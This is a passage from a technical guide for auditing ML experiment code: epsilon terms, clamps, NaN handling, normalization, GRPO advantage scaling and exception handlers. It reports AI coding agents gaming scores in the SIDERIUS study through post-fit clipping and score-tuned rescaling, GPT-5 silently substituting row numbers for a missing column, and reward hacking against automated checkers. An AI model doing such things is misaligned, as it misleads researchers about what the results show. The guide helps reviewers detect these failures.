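z = torch.tensor([0., -200.])
torch.log(torch.softmax(z, dim=0) + 1e-8)  # second value: -18.4
torch.log_softmax(z, dim=0)                # second value: -200
```

### Adam's epsilon

Most researchers train neural networks with the Adam optimizer, whose published formula contains an epsilon term. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. As *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) writes it, each step moves the weight by

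−α · m / (√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate and both averages include a correction for having started at zero.

Without ε, making every gradient 1,000 times smaller would leave the step unchanged, because m and √v would both shrink by that factor. With ε, small gradients give smaller steps. If the gradient stays at a constant value g, then m is g and √v is |g|, so ε shortens the step by a fraction ε/(|g| + ε). This is the error from the table of denominators, with |g| in place of b. At the usual ε of 1e-8, a weight whose gradient is 1e-8 moves half as far as it would without ε.

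Such small gradients do occur in research. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to split a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that averaging the gradient over a batch often made it so small that Adam's steps depended on the scale of the loss. Many of the runs therefore used an ε of 6.25e-10. An assistant that changes a loss from a sum over 1,000 examples to an average makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller. With Adam, this change is harmless only while √v stays well above ε.

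Larger models can run into the same trouble. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) found that gradients shrank as models grew and as the learning rate rose, until their typical size came close to 1e-8. For a model with 4.8 billion parameters, at the highest learning rate tested, lowering ε to 1e-15 improved the loss. Raising it to 1e-6, which an assistant might well do "for numerical stability", made training diverge. However, *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) found that very small values also made training unstable. The paper describes a variant of Adam that replaces the division with an arctangent and needs no ε.

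The effect can be confined to part of a model. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of √v in a small language model with about 20 million parameters. With ε at 1e-8, √v was at or below ε for 11% to 21% of the entries in the embedding, the table that converts words or word fragments into vectors, and for 9% to 19% in the output layer. In the layers between, the share was practically zero. With ε at 1e-6, the embedding's share rose to between 40% and 71%. An average over the whole model would partly hide this, so it is better to check each layer separately.

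Still, many experiments tolerate a wide range of ε values. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tested four values in short training runs. At the best learning rate, varying ε between 1e-10 and 1e-6 changed the loss by less than 0.07 nats, and 1e-6 was slightly better than the default. At 1e-4, the loss rose by 0.10 nats for a narrow model and 0.30 nats for one four times as wide. Comparing the two widths at that setting would therefore have underestimated the benefit of width by 0.20 nats.

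*A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε* (2026) offers an explanation for these apparently conflicting results. Training on small random batches makes the gradient noisy, and the noise keeps √v from becoming very small, whatever the value of ε. Lowering ε then has little effect, but raising it above the noise level still shortens the steps. Some tasks benefit from a very large ε. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for each internal component of a language model to find out which components matter for its output. For fine-grained components they set ε to 1e-2, because Adam with a small ε ignores the magnitude of the gradient, which can make it learn less from the same data. Good values in these studies range from 1e-15 to 1e-2, so a reviewer can't judge ε by its size alone.

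A reviewer can measure the effect of ε during a run with little extra computation. Since m and v don't depend on ε directly, the program can compute each step with both the actual ε and another value, and apply only the step with the actual ε. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* uses this method. *Watch Your Step* (2026) similarly compares the steps with ε = 1e-8 and ε = 0. The error, measured as the length of the difference divided by the length of the step without ε, began near 0 and approached 1 by the end of training, so a check in the first few hundred steps would have missed the problem. The formula in that paper puts ε inside the square root, where 1e-8 has about the same effect on tiny gradients as 1e-4 outside it, so the error would probably have been smaller with the usual placement.

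This comparison shows how much ε changes each step the run took. It can't show where a run with a different ε would have ended up, because its weights, and so its later gradients, would have been different.

### Clamping noise at zero

Some quantities cannot be negative in theory, but noisy estimates of them can be. Code often clamps these estimates at zero because a negative value is obviously wrong. The clamp increases the average because it raises the estimates that fall below zero without lowering those that are too high.

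Suppose the true value is zero and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s. Write each estimate as s·z, where z has the standard normal density φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π). The clamp turns the negative half into zeros, so the average is

s · ∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s.

Averaging more estimates doesn't reduce this bias if the code clamps each one first. Clamping the average instead is much better, because the noise in an average of 10,000 independent estimates is only s/100.

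The bias shrinks as the true value rises above the noise, from about 0.08s when the true value equals s to less than 0.01s when it is 2s. The clamp therefore distorts results most when the true effect is at or near zero, and many experiments are run to find out whether an effect is zero.

Clamping at zero can also create a false difference between conditions. Suppose neither of two treatments has any effect, but the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, perhaps because the second had a quarter as many samples per estimate. After clamping, the averages are 0.04 and 0.08, so the second treatment seems to have twice the effect of the first. Clamped KL values, which are common in interpretability experiments, can have this problem.

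Sometimes a clamp at a theoretical limit only corrects rounding error. The cosine of the angle between two vectors can't exceed 1, but a program might compute it as 1.0000002. Clamping that to 1 is fine, while clamping 1.3 to 1 would hide a bug. To tell the two cases apart, the code can check how far the value exceeds the limit before clamping it.

```python
assert c.abs().max() <= 1 + 1e-5
c = c.clamp(-1, 1)
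```

If the experimenter saved only the clamped values, a histogram can still show roughly how often the clamp acted, because the values it changed all sit exactly at the limit. Reviewers can compare these counts between conditions.

### NaN gradients from a branch the program did not use

Another common guard computes a risky expression only where it seems safe. The *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* for JAX, a numerical library that many machine-learning researchers use, has this example.

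```python
def my_log(x):
    return jnp.where(x > 0., jnp.log(x), 0.)
```

At x = 0 the function returns 0, as intended, but its gradient is NaN because `where` computes both branches, including the logarithm, for every x and then picks one. In the backward pass, the unused branch gets a gradient of zero, which the chain rule multiplies by the derivative of log(x) at zero. That derivative is infinite, and zero times infinity is NaN. The library then adds the gradients from the two branches, so the NaN reaches x.

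PyTorch's *Distinguishing between 0 and NaN gradient* lists several versions of the same problem. In one, a program divides 1 by 0 and 1 by 1 and keeps only the second quotient, but the discarded one still produces a NaN in the gradient. In another, a weight b multiplies the values 1, 2 and NaN, and `nansum` adds the products while ignoring the NaN. The sum is correct and its gradient for b should be 3, but PyTorch returns NaN. In both cases, the loss would look normal when printed.

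The fix is to give the unused branch a harmless input. Replacing `jnp.log(x)` with `jnp.log(jnp.where(x > 0., x, 1.))` keeps the program from taking the logarithm of zero, so both branches have finite derivatives. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Incorrect gradient calculation with torch.where and NaNs* recommends the same approach. The substitute value doesn't have to be correct, because `where` discards the value and its gradient as long as neither is NaN.

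### What nan_to_num conceals

An assistant that sees a NaN gradient may add a call to `nan_to_num`. According to PyTorch's *torch.nan_to_num* documentation, by default it replaces NaN with 0 and positive infinity with the largest finite number in the format, about 3.4e38 in 32-bit floating point.

Replacing NaN with zero in gradients removes the NaN but doesn't recover the correct gradient. In the `nansum` example, the weight should receive a gradient of 3 but receives 0. Because a gradient sums contributions from the whole batch, one bad example wipes out the contributions of all the others to that weight. If every batch contains such an example, perhaps because of padding, the weight may never learn anything. The loss can still fall because other weights are learning, and the experimenter may blame the method for the result.

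Applying `nan_to_num` to losses replaces each NaN with zero by default, so a failed batch is recorded as a perfect score. If the loss is 2.0 in 95 of 100 batches and NaN in the other 5, the program reports an average of 1.9 instead of 2.0. A condition that fails more often looks better. The call may not protect training either, because the backward pass can multiply the zero gradient of the replaced loss by an infinite derivative and produce NaN again.

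Kumaresan (2026) gives a real example in *Orion*, a paper on a system of the same name for training language models on Apple's Neural Engine processor. When an earlier system resumed training from saved weights, it always reached a NaN after one step. Kumaresan traced the failure to three bugs. In one of them, the code wrote corrupted weights to disk when their layout didn't match the expected format. The fix listed for this bug replaces NaN gradients with 0 and infinite ones with ±65,504, the limits of the standard 16-bit format. A separate check looks for NaN and infinity in the weights after loading.

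Replacing NaN gradients can't correct a mismatched layout, and the check on loading would miss weights that are wrong but finite. The paper presents 1,000 steps without a NaN as evidence of stable training, but the absence of NaNs is less informative when the code removes them. The falling loss is better evidence. It fell from 12.3 to 6.2 in the first version of the system, but only to about 9 in a faster second version. Kumaresan attributes the gap to the order of the training examples, which may well be right. Counting how often gradients were replaced would have helped to rule out the replacements as a cause.

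### Guards that people added for good reason

Many constants and clamps are correct repairs. *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) searched the histories of PyTorch and TensorFlow for changes related to numerical stability. It found 252, of which 187 were patches, and classified each by its solution.

| Solution | Changes |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the formula | 63 |
| Use higher precision or another number type | 59 |
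| Use a different algorithm | 43 |
| Limit the range of inputs | 21 |
| Relax a test's tolerance | 14 |
| Ignore a test or an exception | 12 |

Some of the rewritten formulas add an epsilon term, such as log(x + epsilon) in place of log(x). In another repair, the developers only moved an existing constant to the end of a sum, because it hadn't prevented underflow where it was. So experts use the same guards as assistants. They also sometimes silence a warning, as in the last two rows, which make up a tenth of the changes.

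Even so, the developers mostly preferred to change the calculation. The standard example is softmax, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. For the logits 10, 100 and 1,000, two of the exponentials overflow in 32-bit floating point and the result contains NaNs. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them first leaves the exact answer unchanged, because the common factor cancels. The largest exponential is then exp(0) = 1, so nothing overflows and the sum can't be zero. Clamping the logits at 50 would also prevent the overflow, but it would make the logits 100 and 1,000 equal.

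A similar problem arises when code computes variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For values near 1,000 with a true variance of 0.01, both terms are about a million, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.06 apart. The result may be zero or negative, and clamping it at zero makes the data appear not to vary. Kloberdanz and colleagues list Welford's algorithm as the stable replacement. It updates the mean and the squared deviations one value at a time, which avoids subtracting two huge numbers.

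A good repair may need both a better formula and a guard. Let y and z be the squared lengths of two vectors. An old version of cosine similarity computed 1/√(yz), capped it at 1/e, and multiplied the dot product by the result. This version could return 1.0000002, although cosine similarity can't exceed 1. The repaired version limits yz to at least e², then divides the dot product by its square root. The new order of operations reduces the rounding error, and the limit still handles vectors of length zero.

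A larger constant can also make a model more accurate numerically. In *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, Baek (2026) raised the epsilon in selected normalization layers of GPT-2 and measured the discrepancy between low-precision and 32-bit calculations. The worst discrepancy was 0.0031 when the layers were selected using a risk estimate and 0.0085 with the same number of interventions on randomly selected layers. The typical discrepancy hardly differed. This measure covers only rounding error, so it doesn't show how much the larger constant changed the model's behavior.

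### Checklist

The most useful number for checking an epsilon term is the share of values close enough to the constant to be affected. The function below computes this share. The code should call it just before adding the constant, separately for each condition.

```python
def share_affected(b, e, factor=100):
    return (~(b.abs() >= factor * e)).float().mean().item()
```

With a factor of 100, it counts the values for which the error could exceed about 1%. The condition is written as "not greater or equal" because a comparison with NaN is always false, so the simpler `b.abs() < factor * e` would count every NaN as unaffected.

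The limits in the checklist are reasonable defaults for an error of about 1%, but experiments on smaller effects need stricter limits. If a line fails its test and no better formula is available, the next step is to rerun the experiment without the guard. Division by a standard deviation needs further checks because the statistic itself may be unsuitable.

| Search for | Compare | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
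| `a / (b + e)` | The smallest values of b in each condition with e | b is positive and at least 100e, and e isn't zero in the number format used |
| `sqrt(x + e)`, `sqrt(x) + e` | x with e if the constant is inside the root, sqrt(x) with e if outside | The position matches the published formula and the value is at least 100e |
| `log(p + e)`, `log(clamp(p))` | The smallest p with e, and the lowest reported value with log(e) | p stays above 100e, or the published method specifies the floor; otherwise compute from logits |
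| `eps=` in an optimizer | √v in each layer with ε, early and late in training | The published method gives this value, or √v stays above 100ε in every layer |
| `clamp`, `clip`, `max(x, 0)` | The share of values outside the limits in each condition | The share is zero, the excess is no larger than rounding error, or the method specifies the clamp and the report gives the firing count |
| `where`, masks, `nansum` | The inputs to the unused branch with the range where the expression is defined | Every input is valid, including those the program later discards, and the gradients are finite |
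| `nan_to_num` | The number of NaN and infinite values before the call, in each condition | The number is zero, or the cause is known, the report gives the count, and no replaced value enters an average or a gradient |

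## Checking normalization and rescaling

Normalization rescales values by a statistic such as their mean, standard deviation or length, so it changes nearly every value, whereas an epsilon term or a clamp usually changes only the values near its limit. Counting how often normalization is applied is therefore of little use, and the results may even look more plausible than before because they now lie in a familiar range. The reviewer has to check whether the rescaled values can still be used to answer the experiment's question.

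### How rescaling changes the question

Suppose one treatment raises an average score from 10 to 12 and another raises it from 10 to 11. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4 in the first experiment and 1 in the second, dividing each effect by its experiment's standard deviation gives 0.5 and 1.0. The second treatment then looks twice as strong, although it raised the score half as much. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things, and an assistant that adds the division has chosen one of them.

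Standardizing, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, can remove an effect completely. If code standardizes each condition separately, every condition ends up with a mean of 0. For example, scores of 2, 4 and 6 in one condition and 20, 40 and 60 in another both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Dividing each vector by its own length discards its magnitude, which can matter a lot in interpretability experiments.

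Standardizing data twice distorts it if the code reuses a stored mean and standard deviation, but is harmless if the code recalculates them each time. With a stored mean of 50 and standard deviation of 10, a value of 60 becomes 1 after the first pass and −4.9 after the second. If only the test data goes through the second pass, the model gets inputs unlike any it trained on, and the experimenter may conclude that the model generalizes badly.

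Computing normalization statistics from data that includes the test set is another problem. The effect is often small when the training and test data are split randomly, but it can be large when the test data is deliberately different. Suppose an experiment tests whether a classifier copes with a faulty sensor that adds two standard deviations to every reading. Standardizing the test set by its own mean removes this shift before the data reaches the classifier, so the classifier appears robust to a fault it was never tested on.

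The usual rule is to rescale using only training data, but this doesn't make every rescaling safe. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) examines standardizing a model's test predictions by its predictions on the training data. With this step, logistic regression scored close to chance on random data, where no classifier can do better than guessing. The paper still rejects the step as a correction because it can overstate performance.

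Sometimes another AI model tells the assistant to normalize. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write prompts to maximise the performance of a coding agent that develops learning algorithms. One prompt requires the agent to normalize both inputs and outputs whenever the task is to predict a number, and supplies code that adds 1e-8 to each standard deviation. It also warns against normalizing twice, using test data for the statistics, and forgetting to convert predictions back to their original units. The coding agent was following instructions, but no researcher had chosen this normalization, so a reviewer should also trace where the prompt came from.

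The prompt also wrongly treats a more than hundredfold difference in mean squared error between datasets as a sign that the conversion is missing or wrong. Mean squared error in original units grows with the square of the target's standard deviation. If the targets have a standard deviation of 1 in one dataset and 100 in another, equally good models have errors that differ by a factor of 10,000. An agent that follows the prompt would then look for a bug in correct code.

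The 1e-8 can also cause problems. A feature that is constant in the training data has a standard deviation of zero, so the code divides by 1e-8. If that feature is just 0.01 higher in the test data, its scaled value is a million.

### A worked example with group rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement-learning method for training language models to reason. The model gives several answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward R. The program then calculates a scaled reward, called the advantage:

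A = (R − mean(R)) / (std(R) + e).

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for the group of answers to one prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The usual formula has no e, but programs add it to the denominator because a group with identical rewards would otherwise produce 0/0.

If half the rewards in a group are 0.001 above the other half, every reward is 0.0005 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.0005. The table shows the advantage of the higher-reward half for this gap and for larger ones.

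| Gap between the halves | Standard deviation | e = 1e-8 | e = 1e-4 | e = 1e-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

With the smallest e, a reward gap of 0.001 trains the model as strongly as the gap between a wrong answer and a right one. If the 0.001 is a bonus for neat formatting, the model learns formatting as strongly as it would learn correctness whenever its answers are otherwise equally good. An e of 1e-2 nearly removes this effect. An assistant that changes e "for stability" therefore also changes which differences the model learns from.

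The standard deviation formula also matters slightly. PyTorch's `std` divides by n − 1 by default and NumPy's by n, so normalizing a group of eight with PyTorch would give 0.94 where the table has 1.00.

Dividing by a tiny standard deviation also amplifies noise. With an e of 1e-8, 32-bit rounding errors alone can produce advantages near 1 when rewards are close to 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in a prompt's training update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If that variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0025 while the noise in the rewards stays the same, the limit rises a hundredfold.

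### What the division does to training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their rewards vary least. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the bias more strongly, suggesting that GRPO almost ignores evenly split groups.

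That seems to overstate it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the size of the update when each answer is simply right or wrong. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. For the same contrast between right and wrong answers, the update is proportional to σ with division by σ and to σ² without it. In a group of eight, an even split gives 0.50 with the division and 0.25 without it, while a single right answer gives 0.33 and 0.11. The even split still produces the larger update with the division, but the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.5.

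The division also changes what training maximises. Without it, training maximises the average of p, the model's success rate on a prompt, but with it and large groups, training maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p). The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so an extra percentage point counts about 2.3 times as much at a success rate of 5% as at 50%. When Bay and Yearick applied this to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, the division raised the share of the gradient contributed by extremely easy and extremely hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

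Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. In a simulated training run, the division improved results on the hardest prompts, where the version without it stalled. But if someone compares two training methods and only one program divides, the division confounds the comparison. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the division doesn't remove every bias related to difficulty. Groups with only right or only wrong answers contribute nothing to training, so only mixed groups count. A mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so a prompt with a true success rate of 5% always appears to have a rate of at least 12.5%.

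Liu and colleagues also criticised a rescaling that may have begun as a numerical precaution. GRPO divides the loss for each answer by its length in tokens (word fragments). A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but −0.001 if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less. Popular PPO implementations also divided by length, although PPO's objective does not. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and averaging over that length helps numerical stability.

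When Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. Many researchers had taken the growing length of answers during training as a sign of more advanced reasoning.

### When scaling cancels the experimenter's choice

Experimenters normally give a minor reward a small coefficient so that it stays minor. Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel that coefficient. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. Success earned 10 points and failure none. The agents also got a reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, when their predictions of what they would see next improved.

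When every attempt in a group fails, this small reward can be the main difference between them. Write it as c·s, where c is the coefficient. Leaving aside a penalty for invalid actions, the advantage is

c(s − mean(s)) / (c·std(s) + e).

The coefficient c cancels when c·std(s) is much larger than e, which was 1e-6 in this software. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The scaled values reached between 7 and 9 for all three, with no trend across coefficients, and the agents' final success rates were 0% or 1%. The agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of completing tasks.

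When Wang removed only the division, success rose to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. A run with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the reward no longer did harm, but it didn't help either. Many of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little. The collapse is much stronger evidence, since it occurred with models of three sizes. Wang also switched off the division in a run that had already collapsed, and the agent did not recover, so a rerun meant to test such a step should start from the beginning.

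Reviewers can also use the size of the scaled values to tell which data the code pooled. Each group had four attempts, but the software calculated its statistics over every step of all four, up to 200 values. With PyTorch's default standard deviation, no value can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean of n values. This limit is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200, so scaled values of 7 to 9 could not have come from statistics over four attempts.

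The same limit can make a deliberately large penalty ineffective. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers training in which some answers cheat the automatic checker and an expensive audit examines only some of them. Multiplying the penalty for caught cheats is one way to make up for those that escape. But after normalization in a group of eight, even an enormous penalty can't push an answer's advantage below about −2.5, while every other answer, including an uncaught cheat, gets about +0.35. In an example with four cheating answers, the expected push on cheating was +0.016, compared with −0.468 if the audit had covered everything. The paper's solution is to audit whole groups and apply the correction after normalization.

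### Changes after fitting in the SIDERIUS study

*Beyond a Better Score* (2026) reports how often AI agents rescaled or clipped the output of models they had trained. Ma, Venetoulias and colleagues built SIDERIUS, a system of agents that develops machine-learning models for physics data, and compared it with two general coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents had to build models that recover clean signals from noisy recordings, and they could score their models while developing them. The recordings came from a dark-matter detector into which physicists had injected known signals.

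A model counted as valid only if it passed automatic checks for collapsed output, such as too few distinct values, and a review of how the agent had built it. An AI judge applied a written rubric, and experts on the team made the final decisions. One rule forbids adding or changing clipping, rounding or similar output steps after the model is trained, or fitted. Another forbids using feedback to choose a new output scale after that point.

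| System | Completed models | New clipping or rounding after fitting | Rescaling from feedback after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 224 | 24 | 52 |
| Codex | 353 | 79 | 67 |
| SIDERIUS, directed by an AI model, with data analysis | 169 | 79 | 119 |
| SIDERIUS, three other configurations | 110 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 856 completed models, 182 broke the clipping rule and 313 broke at least one of the two rules. Under the full rubric, 2.6% of the models proposed by Claude Code and 1.6% of those proposed by Codex were valid, compared with 63.8% for the best SIDERIUS configuration.

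Reviewers rejected 733 models for breaking the rubric, and 616 of these had passed the automatic checks. Rescaling can help a model pass those checks. One SIDERIUS model forced its output to a typical amplitude of 3.6 units, and the automatic check required a standard deviation of at least 3.2. When reviewers halved the input, the output stayed the same size. The model had replaced the signal's strength, which is part of what a physicist wants to measure, with a constant.

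A reviewer applying the clipping rule needs to know the order of events as well as the final code. Codex trained one model for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and then wrapped it in a clamp, which broke the rule. For another model, Codex specified both the training and the clamp in a single command before the training ran, so Ma and colleagues cleared that model of the timing violation. Timing is a reasonable test of whether an agent could have chosen the clamp after seeing the results, but it doesn't show whether the clamp distorts the output. A reviewer would still need to count how often the clamp fires in both models.

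These figures don't measure how often silent safeguards occur. Ma and colleagues refined the rubric while inspecting the same runs, and nobody has yet tested it on new ones. The agents didn't see the rubric while they worked, so a violation doesn't mean that an agent knowingly broke a rule. The timing rules were also hard to apply. When the team reviewed 105 provisionally excluded models, it reversed 12 exclusions because reviewers had been too quick to treat output steps fixed before training as changes made after it.

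### Score-seeking, defensive and accidental changes

Many of the changes in the SIDERIUS study were attempts to raise the score. For example, one Claude Code model multiplied its signal repair by 1.85. The agent had estimated a factor of 1.53 from the available data, then raised it by 21% using an earlier model's official score. A defensive change is made for other reasons, such as to keep the output within the range that a file format can store. The clipping rule covers both kinds, because a change can violate it without raising the score or being made with bad intent. The study doesn't report how many of the 182 were defensive.

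A reviewer can often tell a defensive change from a score-seeking one by finding out how the agent chose the constant. A limit that comes from a file format or a physical law is probably defensive, while a factor that comes from trying several values and comparing scores is score-seeking. A good score can't show that a score-seeking change is harmless, because the agent chose the change for its effect on that score, so the reviewer needs data that the agent never used for scoring.

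Other harmful rescaling is a mistake. In two SIDERIUS models, the program forced the output to have a mean of 0 while the target values were near 128. With errors this large, the loss function had the same slope, −1, at every point of the output. Subtracting the mean from the output also subtracts the gradient's own mean from the gradient, which left −1 − (−1) = 0. The models therefore got practically no signal about the shape of the waveform. Experts attributed the failure to an implementation error but still put both models in the same "gaming" category as the score-seeking models.

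### Tracing a rescaling step

First, the experimenter should list every line that subtracts a mean or divides by a standard deviation, length, maximum or count, and find where the research plan or published method specifies it. The list should include library defaults. In Wang's experiments, a single setting, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`, determined whether training collapsed or ran normally, and a search of the experimenter's own files might have missed it. If neither the plan nor the method specifies a step, the experimenter should either remove it or add it to the plan and report it.

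Under the SIDERIUS rubric, reviewers should work out the normalization that the program actually executes, including its epsilon. The layer's name is not enough, because a layer that is supposed to fix the output's amplitude may not do so when the variance is smaller than the epsilon. Printing the mean and standard deviation after each step exposes double normalization. Normalizing the training data once gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalizing it again with the stored mean m and standard deviation s gives −m/s and 1/s, or −5 and 0.1 for the stored values of 50 and 10 used earlier.

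The reviewer should check which examples the program uses to calculate each statistic, and whether it stores the statistic or recalculates it during testing. A quick test is to change one test example and run the evaluation again. If the predictions for other test examples change, the program is probably calculating statistics from the test data. This test won't detect saved statistics that were calculated from the whole dataset, so the reviewer should also recalculate the statistics from the training data alone and compare them with the saved values.

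Finally, the program should save the raw values so that the reviewer can compare the conditions before and after scaling. With group rewards, it helps to print the gap between the highest and lowest raw reward beside the largest advantage. A large advantage with a tiny gap suggests that the model is learning from differences nobody meant to matter.

If the experiment is about magnitude, the reviewer can also halve the input, as Ma and colleagues did. The output of one linear Codex model shrank to 0.502 of its original size, close to the expected half. A nonlinear model's output may not shrink in proportion, but an output that doesn't change at all needs an explanation. If the raw and scaled comparisons favour different conditions, the finding depends on the rescaling, and the experimenter has to decide which comparison answers the research question.

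## Checking exception handlers and fallback paths

An exception handler can replace a calculation with something else, whereas an epsilon term or a clamp only alters it. The harm depends largely on how much the replacement looks like a real measurement. People notice a missing file, but they may believe a zero and have little reason to doubt a complete table of made-up data. Roughly from least to most harmful, a program can ignore the error, return a default value, fill in a missing setting, skip the failing item, switch to a simpler method or substitute synthetic data. Handlers that caught or suppressed too many errors were the most common finding in Parris's matched comparison, so a reviewer will probably see many of the milder forms.

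### Ignoring the error

A handler that contains only `pass` does little harm if the failed line was saving a plot, but more if later code needs the result.

```python
for q in questions:
    try:
        score = grade(q)
    except Exception:
        pass
    scores.append(score)
```

If `grade` fails on the seventh question, `score` still holds the value from the sixth, and the program records it again. The list has the right length and contains only real scores, so neither a count nor a histogram reveals the mistake. The program stops only if the first question fails, because `score` doesn't exist yet.

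`except Exception` also catches the programmer's own mistakes, such as a misspelt variable name. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a tool that added a new check to eight scripts but left out an import the check needed. The check failed in all eight, but a handler caught the error and let the scripts continue without the check, and every test still passed.

### Returning a default value

Returning an empty list after an error can be as misleading as returning a zero. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 28 incidents from four AI agent systems they built for Earth science. In one system, a software update broke the component that searched the scientific literature. The program treated the crash as an empty search result, so it told users it had found no relevant documents and answered without any. The developers discovered the fault later, when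 they found the same error 28 times in the logs.

Tools for diagnosing faults can have this problem too. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a system in which a backup failed for 60 days. The operating system was denying disk access to both the backup program and the tools that the developers used to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal.

A default value is safer if a successful call could never return it. An accuracy of −1 meets that condition, but it can still be included in an average. If 95 tests average 0.80 and five others fail and return −1, the program reports an average of 0.71. `None` is better because Python raises an error when later code tries to add it to a number. The effect of NaN depends on the library. NumPy's `mean` returns NaN, but pandas, a library for tables of data, leaves NaN values out of the average by default.

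### Filling in missing settings

Many programs read their settings from a dictionary and supply a default in case a setting is missing.

```python
lr = config.get("learning_rate", 1e-3)
temperature = config.get("temperature") or 1.0
```

Suppose an experiment compares learning rates of 1e-4 and 1e-2, but the configuration file calls the setting `lr`. Both conditions then train at the default of 1e-3, and the experimenter concludes that the learning rate makes no difference. The second line fails even when the name is right, because Python treats 0 as false. A temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token, becomes 1.0. A default like this can also determine the verdict of an automated grader.

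No error occurs in either case, so a search for `except` will miss these lines. Writing `config["learning_rate"]` instead makes the program stop if the name is wrong. Saving the results with the settings the program actually used also helps, as does listing any settings in the file that it never read.

*When Errors Become Narratives* reports a similar mismatch in an audit program. The program read the code for each check from one field of a file, but the code for 67 checks was in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran an empty string for each of these checks and recorded a pass. The developers found out when they deliberately broke something to test a new check, and the check passed anyway.

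An assistant may also make up a substitute when asked to fix a missing name. Jamie Twiss described a small trial of this in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a January 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum. Twiss gave several models a short program that added 1 to a column called `index_value`, which the data did not contain, along with the resulting error message. The models had to return finished code without commentary. No edit can solve this, because the data is missing. In ten attempts each, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mostly pointed out the missing column or added code to help the user find the cause. GPT-5 used the row number in place of the missing column every time. Its program runs, and with pandas' default numbering it fills the new column with 1, 2, 3 and so on.

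One program and ten attempts per model are too few to establish a trend, and the ban on commentary removed the easiest way to report the problem. Still, the repaired line is hard to catch in review because it has no exception handler or default value. The reviewer has to compare each column the analysis uses with the one in the research plan.

### Skipping the items that fail

Skipping a failed item seems more honest than inventing a score for it, but it changes which items the average describes.

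```python
for p in prompts:
    try:
        scores.append(evaluate(p))
    except RuntimeError:
        continue
```

Suppose there are 150 short prompts and 50 long ones. The model scores 0.80 on the short prompts and would score 0.40 on the long ones, but the program runs out of memory on the long ones and skips them. The correct average is (150 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.40)/200 = 0.70, but the program reports 0.80.

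More generally, let s be the share of items that the program skips, m the average score of the completed items and k the average that the skipped items would have had. The correct average is (1 − s)m + sk, and the program reports m, so the error is

m − [(1 − s)m + sk] = s(m − k).

In this example, the error is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. The error is small if the program skips few items or if the skipped items would have scored about the same as the others. The second condition often fails, because long or unusual inputs tend to be harder for both the model and the program.

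If one condition needs more memory than another, skipping prompts that run out of memory becomes a confound. Suppose method A completes all 200 prompts and scores 0.70. Method B gives the same answers but stores extra data while it runs, so it skips the 50 long prompts and scores 0.80. Comparing the methods on the 150 prompts that both completed removes the false gain but leaves long prompts untested. If nobody can rerun the skipped prompts, the experimenter can still report the range of possible averages for B, which is 0.60 to 0.85 if each prompt is scored between 0 and 1.

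Memory failures are a realistic worry with code written by agents. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of physics papers. The agents frequently stored large matrices in full, zeros included, when the problem called for a compact format, and ran out of memory. The handler above would also hide unrelated bugs, because PyTorch raises a `RuntimeError` both when a GPU runs out of memory and when two matrices have incompatible shapes.

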